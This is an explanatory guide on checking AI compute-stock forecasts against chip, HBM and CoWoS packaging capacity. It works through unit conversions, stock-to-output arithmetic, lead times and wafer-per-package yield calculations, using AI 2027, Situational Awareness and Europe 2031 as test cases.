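# Chips, packaging and memory needed by AI scenarios: how to check compute forecasts against manufacturing capacity

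## What an AI accelerator is made of and why scenarios need a manufacturing check

An AI accelerator is a processor package for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are familiar examples, and Google, Amazon and AMD design their own. Each package contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory beside them. Large data centres hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and the number a company owns largely determines how big a model it can train and how many copies it can run.

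Forecasts of advanced AI tend to assume a compute stock, meaning all the AI computing power that the world, or one company, has installed at a given date. A manufacturing check means working out which factory products that stock would require and whether factories could supply them in time. Most of the work is arithmetic, but it depends on knowing what goes into one accelerator and who makes each part.

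### From blank wafer to installed server

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory. Its engineers set high-level requirements, turn them into a detailed model of the circuit's logic, and use software to translate the model into a physical blueprint. The think tank IAPS describes this process in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia then sends the blueprint to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For leading accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.

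TSMC starts from a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across. The industry measures the capacity of a chip factory, or fab, in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. Machines build up the circuits on the wafer layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

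A node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. TSMC's most recent nodes are called N5, N3 and N2, or 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. These labels identify generations and do not give the size of every feature (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). The H100 and its successor generation, Blackwell, use variants of N5. Some newer designs from Google and AMD use N3.

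A lithography machine can print a single chip, or die, of at most about 800 square millimetres, a ceiling called the reticle limit. The H100's die is already close to that limit, according to *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, a 2024 article by Liu and Wong, then TSMC's chairman and chief scientist. A designer who wants more silicon in one accelerator therefore has to join several dies. The foundry cuts each finished wafer into dies, and the share that work is called the yield. The term is also used for the share of finished packages that work.

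The memory comes from other factories. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a control die and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, called through-silicon vias. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only large producers. *The Chronicle of TSMC CoWoS* (Nenni, 2026) gives 8 to 12 DRAM dies per stack and six to eight stacks per package for current advanced products. Counting stacks takes some care because some may be disabled. The H100 has six stacks around its die, but IAPS notes that its two main versions ship with only five enabled.

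Memory and logic manufacturing also overlap more than they used to. The base die, the control die at the bottom of the memory stack, links the memory layers to the processor. SK Hynix relies on TSMC to make the base die for HBM4, the newest generation, according to Mint's *Nvidia's memory chip push with Taiwan's TSMC*.

Logic and memory now have to sit close enough together to exchange data over thousands of parallel connections. An ordinary package base cannot carry wiring that fine, so the manufacturer puts both on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, and the name follows the order of the work:

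- TSMC makes a wafer of interposers. SemiAnalysis, in *AI expansion supply chain analysis*, compares this stage to the fabrication of a traditional chip wafer.
- It bonds the logic dies and HBM stacks to the interposer wafer through tiny solder bumps. This is the "chip on wafer".
- It thins the wafer from below until the vertical wires show, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer into separate units, in the sequence that WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* sets out.
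- The unit then goes onto a substrate, the main body of the package, usually of organic material, which connects it to the circuit board.

Yield is a concern because a package that fails can waste good logic dies and memory. Nenni puts the spacing of the small bumps at around 40 micrometres, which requires placement accurate to less than one micrometre. The interposer also comes in several versions. TSMC's *CoWoS* page lists a silicon version (CoWoS-S) for interposers up to about 2,700 square millimetres. For larger packages, TSMC recommends a version with polymer and copper wiring (CoWoS-R) or one that embeds small silicon bridges (CoWoS-L).

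Testing and final assembly come next, and outside packaging firms do some of this work. In April 2025, NVIDIA named Amkor and SPIL as its partners for packaging and testing in Arizona, and Foxconn and Wistron as its partners for assembling servers in Texas. The server assemblers mount the packages on boards and the boards in racks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a working cluster also needs network switches, adapters and optical links.

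The main stages differ in who controls them, how the industry counts their capacity and how long before shipment they happen. The market shares below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, and from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. The timings are Epoch AI's.

| Input | Main producers | Usual measure of capacity | Time before the accelerator ships |
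|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC, about 90% of advanced-node production | Wafer starts per month | About 16 weeks |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; the largest has about 57% | Gigabytes, stacks or dollars per year | At least 8 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | CoWoS wafers per month | About 8 weeks |

An accelerator that ships in early January 2027 therefore contains a logic die from about September 2026, so a check that compares 2027 shipments with 2027 wafers is off by a few months.

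Capacity at one stage also doesn't guarantee finished accelerators. In 2025, Nvidia promised AI supercomputers made entirely in the United States, and TSMC's Arizona fab now produces Blackwell dies. But they are all still shipped across the Pacific for packaging, and no US factory makes HBM, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. The plants that should close those gaps will not start production before 2028.

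### Where a scenario can outrun the factories

A scenario gives the stock of compute at a date, but factories deliver wafers and packages by the month, and readers seldom see the conversion between the two. A scenario can be coherent (revenue pays for data centres, data centres train better models, and better models bring in revenue) and still need more packages in some year than any company plans to make.

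More money does not add manufacturing capacity quickly. A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on know-how that is hard to replicate, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists among the barriers to entry. Established producers also need time to expand. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October 15 earnings call, reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans another N3 fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production starting in the first half of 2028. If a scenario requires N3 wafers in 2027, they must come from other fabs.

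The result of a manufacturing check also depends on which input is checked. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Checking a 2025 forecast against logic wafers alone would have shown ample room for growth, even though packaging and memory were close to fully committed.

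Three scenarios serve as the main test cases.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a leading AI company that automates its own research and has superintelligent systems at work by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), its supplement on computing power, projects the global compute stock from growth in wafer, packaging and memory production, and warns that public information on all of this is scarce.

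Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithms to AI that matches and then far exceeds human ability. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects the growth of the largest training clusters to the end of the decade and argues that industry could build the power plants and chip fabs they require.

Europe 2031, by Daan Juijn and seven co-authors, is a story of Europe's decline over five years during an AI race between the United States and China. In its *Summary* (2026), a growing compute shortage leads the US government to ration advanced AI by country, and the story ends with the United States trying to take control of ASML.

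All of these scenarios take manufacturing into account. Dean and Aschenbrenner both make explicit arguments about chip supply, so a check of their work mostly tests the growth rates they chose. Europe 2031 has a plot driven by scarcity, so a check would test whether a shortage that severe is plausible.

The industry has so few producers that a handful of company plans covers most of world supply, which makes compute forecasts easier to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments monitor AI chip production at the memory, logic, packaging, testing and server stages, arguing that a supply chain with so few producers would be relatively easy to watch.

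### The steps of the check

1. Fix the unit. Many scenarios count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given amount of computing power, and the figure means little until one knows which number format the author used for the comparison.
2. Turn the stock into annual output, the accelerators or computing power that factories make in one year. A stock that doubles within a year needs a year's output at least as large as everything installed before it.
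3. Convert the annual output into each input. This takes an input coefficient: the logic wafers, CoWoS wafers or gigabytes of HBM that a million accelerators require, with an allowance for yield.
4. Find the binding input, the one that runs out first. It sets how many accelerators anyone can build, however plentiful the others are.
5. Look upstream, at what the suppliers themselves have to buy. EUV machines are the obvious case, but blank wafers belong here too, since five firms make about 90% of them.
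6. Test growth and lead times. Compare the required growth with what the industry has managed before, and ask whether the decision to build would have had to come earlier than the scenario allows. Lead time is the span from that decision to output in volume.
7. Weigh the capacity forecasts. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI works from year-end estimates by the trade site SemiWiki and the market-research firm TrendForce. Such estimates have a track record, and the check should use them with that record in view.
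8. Give a verdict. Say whether existing and announced capacity covers the scenario, whether it needs an expansion faster than any on record, or whether lead times rule it out.

The result is a required growth rate or share of supply, such as how fast CoWoS output would have to grow each year or what fraction of all N3 wafers AI would have to use. These numbers are useful because readers can check them against published figures. If a skeptic objects that the required rate is too high, the scenario's defenders have to explain where the extra capacity would come from.

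They do depend on current designs, because the input coefficients describe accelerators as companies build them now. A shortage can lead companies to change those designs. *일단 물량부터 달라*, a late October 2026 report by 이 for the Korean news agency Newspim, said that Nvidia was considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of the planned 12 for its coming Rubin Ultra accelerator. In theory, the same number of DRAM dies would then fill one and a half times as many stacks. Each stack would hold less memory, but Nvidia could ship more accelerators. A check based on the old design would set the ceiling on accelerators too low.

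The arithmetic also leaves open whether manufacturers will be willing to build the capacity. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the biggest roadblock might be TSMC "not even trying", since the company expected much slower growth in AI demand than he did. That worry looks weaker now. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports a capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year and a promise from TSMC's finance chief of sufficient CoWoS capacity for customers. But the promise doesn't include a figure for wafers per month, and TSMC may still expect much less demand than a scenario assumes.

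A supply check also cannot establish that there will be enough demand or money. Factories might be able to make every accelerator in a scenario but receive orders for only half of them. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the trading platform eToro, expects chipmakers to be affected quickly if the largest buyers slow their spending because of funding costs or because AI labs hold back new models.

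## Fixing the unit and turning a stock into yearly output

Scenarios measure AI hardware in five units, and the exchange rates between them shift with every chip generation.

- Packages are the physical accelerators that come off a packaging line.
- H100-sized die area is the total area of logic silicon divided by the area of one H100 die. It follows wafer demand most closely.
- H100-equivalents (H100e) express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s.
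- FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI work. Hardware has a rate in FLOP per second, while a training run has a total.
- Gigawatts measure the electricity that the chips draw, or that whole data centres draw.

Most scenarios publish H100e or gigawatts, and the H100e is the harder of the two to pin down.

### What counts as one H100

Dean defines the unit for AI 2027, the H100 equivalent (H100e), by Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls. TPP multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its rate doubles with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same. A chip with a TPP of 31,600 counts as two H100e.

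*AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's public database of accelerator shipments, uses a simpler rule. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e. The two rules agree for most chips because halving the bits per number usually doubles a chip's peak speed.

Methods of converting chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) give different results for chips with extra hardware for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e at 16 or 8 bits. But Nvidia rates the B300's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed, and the H100 has no 4-bit circuits. Using TPP at the 4-bit rate, the B300 is worth about 3.8 H100e. Comparing its 4-bit rate directly with the H100's 8-bit rate gives about 7.6.

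Sparsity can add another factor of two. Chipmakers often advertise a peak rate that assumes the model's weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. Epoch AI counts only dense operations, which exclude this gain. Dividing a new chip's sparse rate by the H100's dense rate doubles the H100e count for the same amount of silicon.

The size of the stock also depends on which chips are counted. Dean counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, roughly a quarter of an H100's. This excludes Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip for the Chinese market, which Epoch AI includes at about 0.15 H100e, or a TPP near 2,400.

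All of these counts compare arithmetic speed, but running a large model also depends on how much memory a chip has and how fast it can read it. The H200 is an H100 with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and Epoch AI counts each of them as one H100e. (Dean calls TPP "a strong proxy" for inference, meaning the running of finished models, but switches to memory bandwidth when he estimates how many AI researchers a company could run.)

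Epoch AI has since built an index for this purpose. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, describes it as covering memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents do long tasks. The modelled request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this index, one GB300, the server version of the B300, equals eight H200s, compared with about 2.5 by peak arithmetic.

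Direct measurements can show an even larger gap. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find the largest number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of about 41. But the result depends heavily on the model and the speed target. When Epoch AI tested its index on one model, Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half what the index predicted.

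So the same two chips differ by a factor of 2.5, 8 or 41, depending on the measure. The factor of 2.5 is the safest for a manufacturing check because it comes from fixed specifications and converts directly back into packages. The larger ratios matter for estimating how many AI copies a given stock of chips can run.

### A million packages in each unit

The table converts one million packages of three Nvidia generations. The H100 and B300 columns use Epoch AI's ratios and chip power. The Rubin column uses Dean's April 2025 projection, made before the chip existed, that it would have six times the H100's 16-bit speed and 2.4 times its die area. Anyone checking 2027 shipments should replace the projected values with the shipped product's specifications.

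| One million packages | H100 | B300 | Rubin (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-sized dies | 1 million | about 2 million | about 2.4 million |
| H100e | 1 million | 2.5 million | 6 million |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP per second | 1 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Total FLOP, 100-day training run | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Power of the chips alone | 0.7 GW | 1.4 GW | no figure |
| Power of the whole site | about 1.4 GW | about 2.8 GW | no figure |

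The training total is the peak rate multiplied by the number of seconds and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. The table uses 40% utilisation, as Dean does. The site figures use Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity.

The number of packages needed to supply a given amount of H100e depends on the chip generation, as the table shows. An annual output of 10 million H100e takes 10 million packages if the chips are H100s, about 4 million if they are B300s, and about 1.7 million if they are Rubins as Dean projected them. The silicon area falls more slowly, from 10 million H100-sized dies to about 8 million for B300s and 4 million for Rubins. A forecaster who assumes the wrong generation can therefore be off by a factor of two in packages even if the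 H100e total is correct.

Computing power can also grow faster than chip count within a single product line. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the mix shifted to more powerful chips, but packaging lines only had to handle about 65% more chips.

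### When the unit changes the conclusion

Europe 2031's compute forecast estimates that China has about 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100e but 11.5% measured in gigawatts, and attributes the gap to less power-efficient Chinese hardware. The two shares imply that China's stock draws about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's.

Chinese-made chips account for part of that. In Epoch AI's data, Huawei's Ascend 910C draws 700 watts and delivers about 0.77 H100e. That is about 900 watts per H100e, compared with about 550 for a B300. The H20 needs far more, nearly 2,700 watts per H100e, because Nvidia designed it to satisfy US export limits. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Together they draw about 600 megawatts but add only about 220,000 H100e.

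Europe 2031 uses gigawatts anyway because its readers plan power grids and its main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which buy the same hardware. That seems reasonable for the purpose. But anyone who takes the 11.5% as China's share of the world's capacity to train models will overestimate that share by more than a factor of two.

Whether a count covers the chips a country owns or the chips it uses can matter as much as the unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100e, counting smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent remotely, whereas a 5% share of a world stock of 20 million would be 1 million. The ChinaTalk author claims confidence only within a factor of ten, but Chinese companies do train models on chips rented abroad, which a count of chips China owns would leave out.

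Growth rates also depend on the unit. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW of power capacity at the end of three successive years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Power capacity grew about 9.5-fold over the two years and computing power about 17-fold, though the second figure is less certain because the conversion assumes a particular mix of chips. A forecaster who applies the H100e growth rate to gigawatts will greatly overestimate future power capacity.

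The units that differ most are peak arithmetic and inference capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6 times, while their capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times. The faster growth came largely from better memory and networking in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, so it didn't take 4.6 times as many wafers. It may also be hard to repeat, since the same index puts the next step, from GB300 to Rubin, at about 2.2 times per chip. Nvidia's advertised gain of up to 30 times is for throughput per megawatt on one workload at one speed setting.

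### From a stock to a year's output

Suppose a scenario gives the world's compute stock at the end of each year. The output that factories have to deliver during a year is

annual output = stock at the end − stock at the start + retirements.

Retirements are chips that owners switch off and have to replace. If the stock grows by a factor g during the year and owners retire no chips, the stock at the start was 1/g of the stock at the end, so the year's output is 1 − 1/g of the final stock.

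AI 2027 has the stock growing by a factor of 2.25 a year, so chips less than a year old make up 56% of it at the end of any year. At a factor of 3.3, the share is 70%. The faster the stock grows, the more of it must be made in the last year of a scenario, so a forecast of the stock in December 2027 is mostly a forecast of output in 2027.

By the same formula, yearly output can rise even as growth slows. In Europe 2031, the stock grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031, while the yearly growth factor falls from around 2.2 to 1.25. A factor of 2.2 would add 36 GW during 2026. In the final year, a factor of 1.25 would add 74 GW, a fifth of the final stock, so factories would have to produce about twice as much as in 2026.

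If a stock grows by a factor of g in one year, it must grow by a factor of 2 − 1/g the next year for yearly output to stay level. For example, after a year in which the stock grows by a factor of 2.2, output still rises if the next year's factor is above about 1.55.

The stock can also grow faster than sales for a while. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the whole stock grew 4.6 times. If sales grow more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth has to slow, and Epoch AI expects it to.

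Epoch AI ignores retirements because recent shipments are much larger than old ones. This works at today's growth rates. If output triples every year and chips last five years, retirements are less than 1% of current output. Ignoring them causes larger errors in scenarios where growth slows. If output grows by a steady 25% a year and chips still last five years, a third of each year's output replaces old chips, so factories have to make about 50% more chips than the stock gains. If growth was fast until recently, the share going to replacements is between these two figures, because few chips are old enough to retire.

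### Counting back to the factory

The output has to exist well before the date in the scenario. According to Epoch AI's timings, a logic die is made about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator, and packaging and memory come about 8 weeks before it. Installation then takes more time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, which reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The delay may be longer when measured from Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before they are delivered.

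This delay has a large effect on the stock in use. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running at that date if chips enter use one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they take two quarters.

If a scenario gives the number of accelerators running on 31 December 2027, and we allow one quarter for installation, the last of them must ship by the end of September. They must go through packaging in early August, and their logic dies must be ready by about mid-June, so TSMC's logic output in the second half of 2027 doesn't count toward that stock.

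When a check uses whole years, the simplest correction is to shift the capacity window. For logic in 2027, the window then runs from September 2026 to September 2027. If the wafer supply for AI grows 2.5-fold a year, the supply in that window is about a quarter lower than in calendar 2027. For packaging and memory, the difference is about 13%.

### How Epoch AI measures the real stock

No public register of accelerators exists, so Epoch AI estimates their numbers from financial figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure for Nvidia, the largest seller. The procedure starts with the revenue from computing hardware that Nvidia reports each quarter, which totalled $111 billion from February to October 2025. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models with the help of remarks from earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price to get the number of chips,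 using for instance $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2025 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200. Finally, it spreads the chips over calendar quarters and multiplies their number by the H100e per chip.

Prices are the weak point, since most of them come from press reports and analysts. One good test is to compare Epoch AI's model with shipment figures that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave in late 2025. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) outside China, and his Blackwell figure came to 3 million packages. The model gives 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.54 million for Blackwell. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, which is a small error for this field, but that newest generation matters most for forecasts.

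The other designers' numbers are harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's revenue, then divides it by a price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It is least confident in its Amazon figures. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

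Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the first release in January 2026, reported a total of more than 15 million H100e. By May, the estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Multiplying the roughly 12 million sold by mid-2025 by Li's growth factor of 2.6 gives a little over 30 million for mid-2026. This last figure is calculated from two of Epoch AI's results and is not a published estimate.

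The measured growth rate has come down. In January, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. The latest estimate is lower. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) puts growth since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year. Much of the difference comes from the starting point, because the newer trend leaves out 2023, when Nvidia brought out the H100 in volume and quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

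For a forecast that starts from today's hardware, growth of 2.5 times a year is the better baseline. Over three years, that rate multiplies annual output by about 16, compared with 36 at 3.3 times a year. Uncertainty about the starting stock matters much less. At 2.5 times a year, misjudging the stock by a factor of 1.5 moves a scenario's date by about five months.

Estimates for single companies are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval is wide because Google does not publish how it splits its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

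### Mistakes to look for in a scenario's table

Most unit errors leave a trace that a reader can find by dividing one column by another.

- Dies in place of packages. Huang's actual words were 6 million Blackwell GPUs, because he counted each of the two dies in a package. Dividing revenue by the number of chips exposes this, since the price per chip comes out at about half of what buyers pay.
- "Chips" with no unit. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch AI for "about 20 million AI chips" and expect 200 million by the end of 2028. The rows of Epoch AI's January table add up to about 20 million physical chips and about 18 million H100e, so the size of the number doesn't settle which one they mean. The date matters as well. If the 20 million is Epoch AI's H100e figure for the end of 2025, doubling every nine months gives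 320 million by the end of 2028.
- A stock in place of a year's output. Subtract each year-end stock from the next and compare the result with the production column. In AI 2027 the stock rises by 22 million H100e in 2026 against an output of 25 million, which leaves a little room for retirements and rounding. If the production column equals the whole stock, the author has asked the factories to rebuild everything each year.
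- One company's growth in place of the world's. AI 2027's leading company increases its compute 40-fold by the end of 2027, but only a factor of about 10 comes from new production. The remaining factor of 4 comes from its larger share of the world's chips.
- Mixed number formats. Divide the FLOP per second by the H100e. The answer should be about 1 × 10¹⁵ for dense 16-bit operations and 2 × 10¹⁵ for dense 8-bit ones. A value of 4 × 10¹⁵ means that the author used the 8-bit rate with sparsity.
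- A power conversion that leaves out the building. Dividing gigawatts by H100e gives about 1.5 kilowatts for Europe 2031 at the start of 2026, if the stock was 20 million H100e. Dean assumes 0.75 for 2025. Even the most efficient chips of that year in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPUs, need about 0.8 kilowatts each per H100e once the rest of the site is included, and a B300 needs about 1.1. AI 2027's gigawatts therefore look too low for its own H100e, and a reader who converts its 15 GW for 2025 at Europe 2031's ratio gets 10 million H100e instead of the 18 million in AI 2027.

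## Converting chips into logic wafers

Once a scenario's annual output is in packages, one formula gives the logic wafers it requires:

wafers = packages × dies per package ÷ (gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Gross dies per wafer is the number of complete dies that fit on a wafer, working or not. The formula includes packaging yield as well as die yield because the logic dies in a failed package are lost too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses the same formula to estimate how many wafers the largest chip designers consume.

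### A worked example: the H100

The H100's die is about 814 mm². The reticle limit is 858 mm², from an exposure field of 26 by 33 mm, according to Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 87 such dies if none were lost. But dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so many positions along the edge hold only part of a die. A common approximation subtracts them:

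gross dies ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. For the H100, the formula gives roughly 87 − 23, or about 63 dies per wafer when only the final result is rounded.

The exact number of dies per wafer depends on the layout. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which reduces the usable diameter to 294 mm and the approximation to 60 dies. But the approximation ignores the die's proportions. If the die measured 26 by 31.3 mm, a simple grid would fit 67 complete dies inside the usable circle. A value of 63 is therefore accurate to within about 6%, and the yield is much more uncertain than that to anyone outside the industry.

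At a die yield of 70%, 63 gross dies become 44 working ones. A packaging yield of 97% reduces that to just under 43 finished accelerators per wafer. A million H100s then need about 23,000 wafers.

Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100 and H200 chips, which use the same die, in 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales data. By the formula, those chips took about 62,000 wafers, or roughly two weeks of the world's N5-class output that year.

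### How much the yield matters

Epoch AI puts typical die yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%, with larger dies at the lower end. A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. In the simplest model, defects land at random and the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If dies of 814 mm² average 0.5 fatal defects each, 61% of them have none. At the same defect density, 78% of dies half that size have none.

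Designers can also sell dies that have defects by disabling the faulty blocks. The effective yield therefore depends on how many faults the product's specification allows. Published yields for particular accelerators are estimates, since chip designers and TSMC don't disclose the actual figures.

The table applies the range to three Nvidia generations, with a packaging yield of 97% throughout.

| Logic wafers per million packages | 50% die yield | 70% die yield | 85% die yield |
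|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (one die) | 33,000 | 23,000 | 19,000 |
| Blackwell B200 or B300 (two H100-sized dies) | 65,000 | 47,000 | 39,000 |
| Rubin (2.4 H100-sized dies, projected) | 79,000 | 56,000 | 46,000 |

The worst yield requires 70% more wafers than the best. Packaging yield has a smaller effect. Blackwell uses a newer, more complex version of CoWoS than the H100, and Epoch AI assumes somewhat lower yields for it. Lowering the packaging yield from 97% to 93% raises the middle value for Blackwell from 47,000 to 49,000 wafers.

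The Rubin row uses Dean's projected silicon area, about 1,950 mm². Two full exposure fields total only 1,716 mm², so a package with that much silicon needs smaller dies beside the two large ones. The Blackwell row applies to a package with two large dies alone.

Newer chips need more wafers per package but fewer per unit of computing power. At 70% yield, making a million H100e takes about 23,000 wafers as H100s, 19,000 as B300s and 9,000 as Rubins with Dean's projected speed. A scenario that keeps the H100's wafers-per-H100e figure through 2027 would overstate its wafer requirement by a factor of about 2.5.

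The node also changes. Rubin uses N3 instead of Blackwell's N5, so spare N5 capacity is no help to a forecast built on Rubins.

### Silicon that scenario counts leave out

An accelerator needs other chips to work, and these now compete with it for wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists the other N3 chips in and around a Rubin system, including Nvidia's Vera CPU, the NVLink 6 switches that connect accelerators within a rack, the larger switches that connect racks, and the signal processors in optical links.

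Two SemiAnalysis estimates suggest how much this adds. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could make about 700,000 Rubins. That is 156,000 wafers per million Rubins, about three times the table's middle value. Patel says that a gigawatt of Rubin data-centre capacity takes about 55,000 N3 wafers and 6,000 N5 wafers. If each Rubin accounts for 2.8 kilowatts of site power, as a B300 does, this implies 154,000 N3 wafers per million Rubins. Rubin probably draws more, which would raise the number of wafers.

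The two estimates come from the same firm, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Low yield alone can't explain the gap from the table, since even 50% yield gives only 79,000 wafers. Companion chips probably account for much of the difference. The same article implies about 73,000 wafers per million of Google's TPU v7 chips.

A check can use both ends of this range. If a scenario's Rubins would require more N3 wafers than are available even at 56,000 wafers per million Rubins, accounting for yield losses and companion chips will only increase the shortfall. Logic is unlikely to be the constraint if there are enough wafers even at 156,000 per million.

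Some packages also contain dies made on different nodes. AMD's MI400 uses N2 for its compute dies and N3 for its supporting tiles, which handle functions such as input and output. For such packages, a forecaster has to apply the formula to each type of die separately, then add up the results for each node.

The base dies under the memory stacks are also logic silicon. Epoch AI assumes a footprint of 11 by 11 mm per stack, so about 520 base dies fit on a wafer. With eight stacks per package and a 90% yield, a million packages need about 18,000 wafers of base dies. These reduce the N5 or N3 wafers available for accelerators only if the base dies are made on the same node rather than an older one.

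### How many wafers the factories deliver

TSMC doesn't publish wafer output by node, but each quarter it reports what share of its wafer revenue came from each node. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer and scales up the result to include other manufacturers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from N3, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC's share is about 90%, so the world total was about 445,000.

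Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to about 1.4 million N3-class wafers and 2.4 million N5-class wafers worldwide. The total is 3.8 million, or about 320,000 a month.

The wafer price is the main uncertainty. Epoch AI's range for N3 is $17,000 to $22,000, which implies that TSMC's fourth-quarter N3 output was between 360,000 and 470,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates TSMC's N3 shipments for the year at about 1.19 million wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 1.28 million. Epoch AI thinks its fixed price may explain the difference, because the average price changes with the mix of customers and N3 variants. The 8% gap is small compared with the uncertainty in yield.

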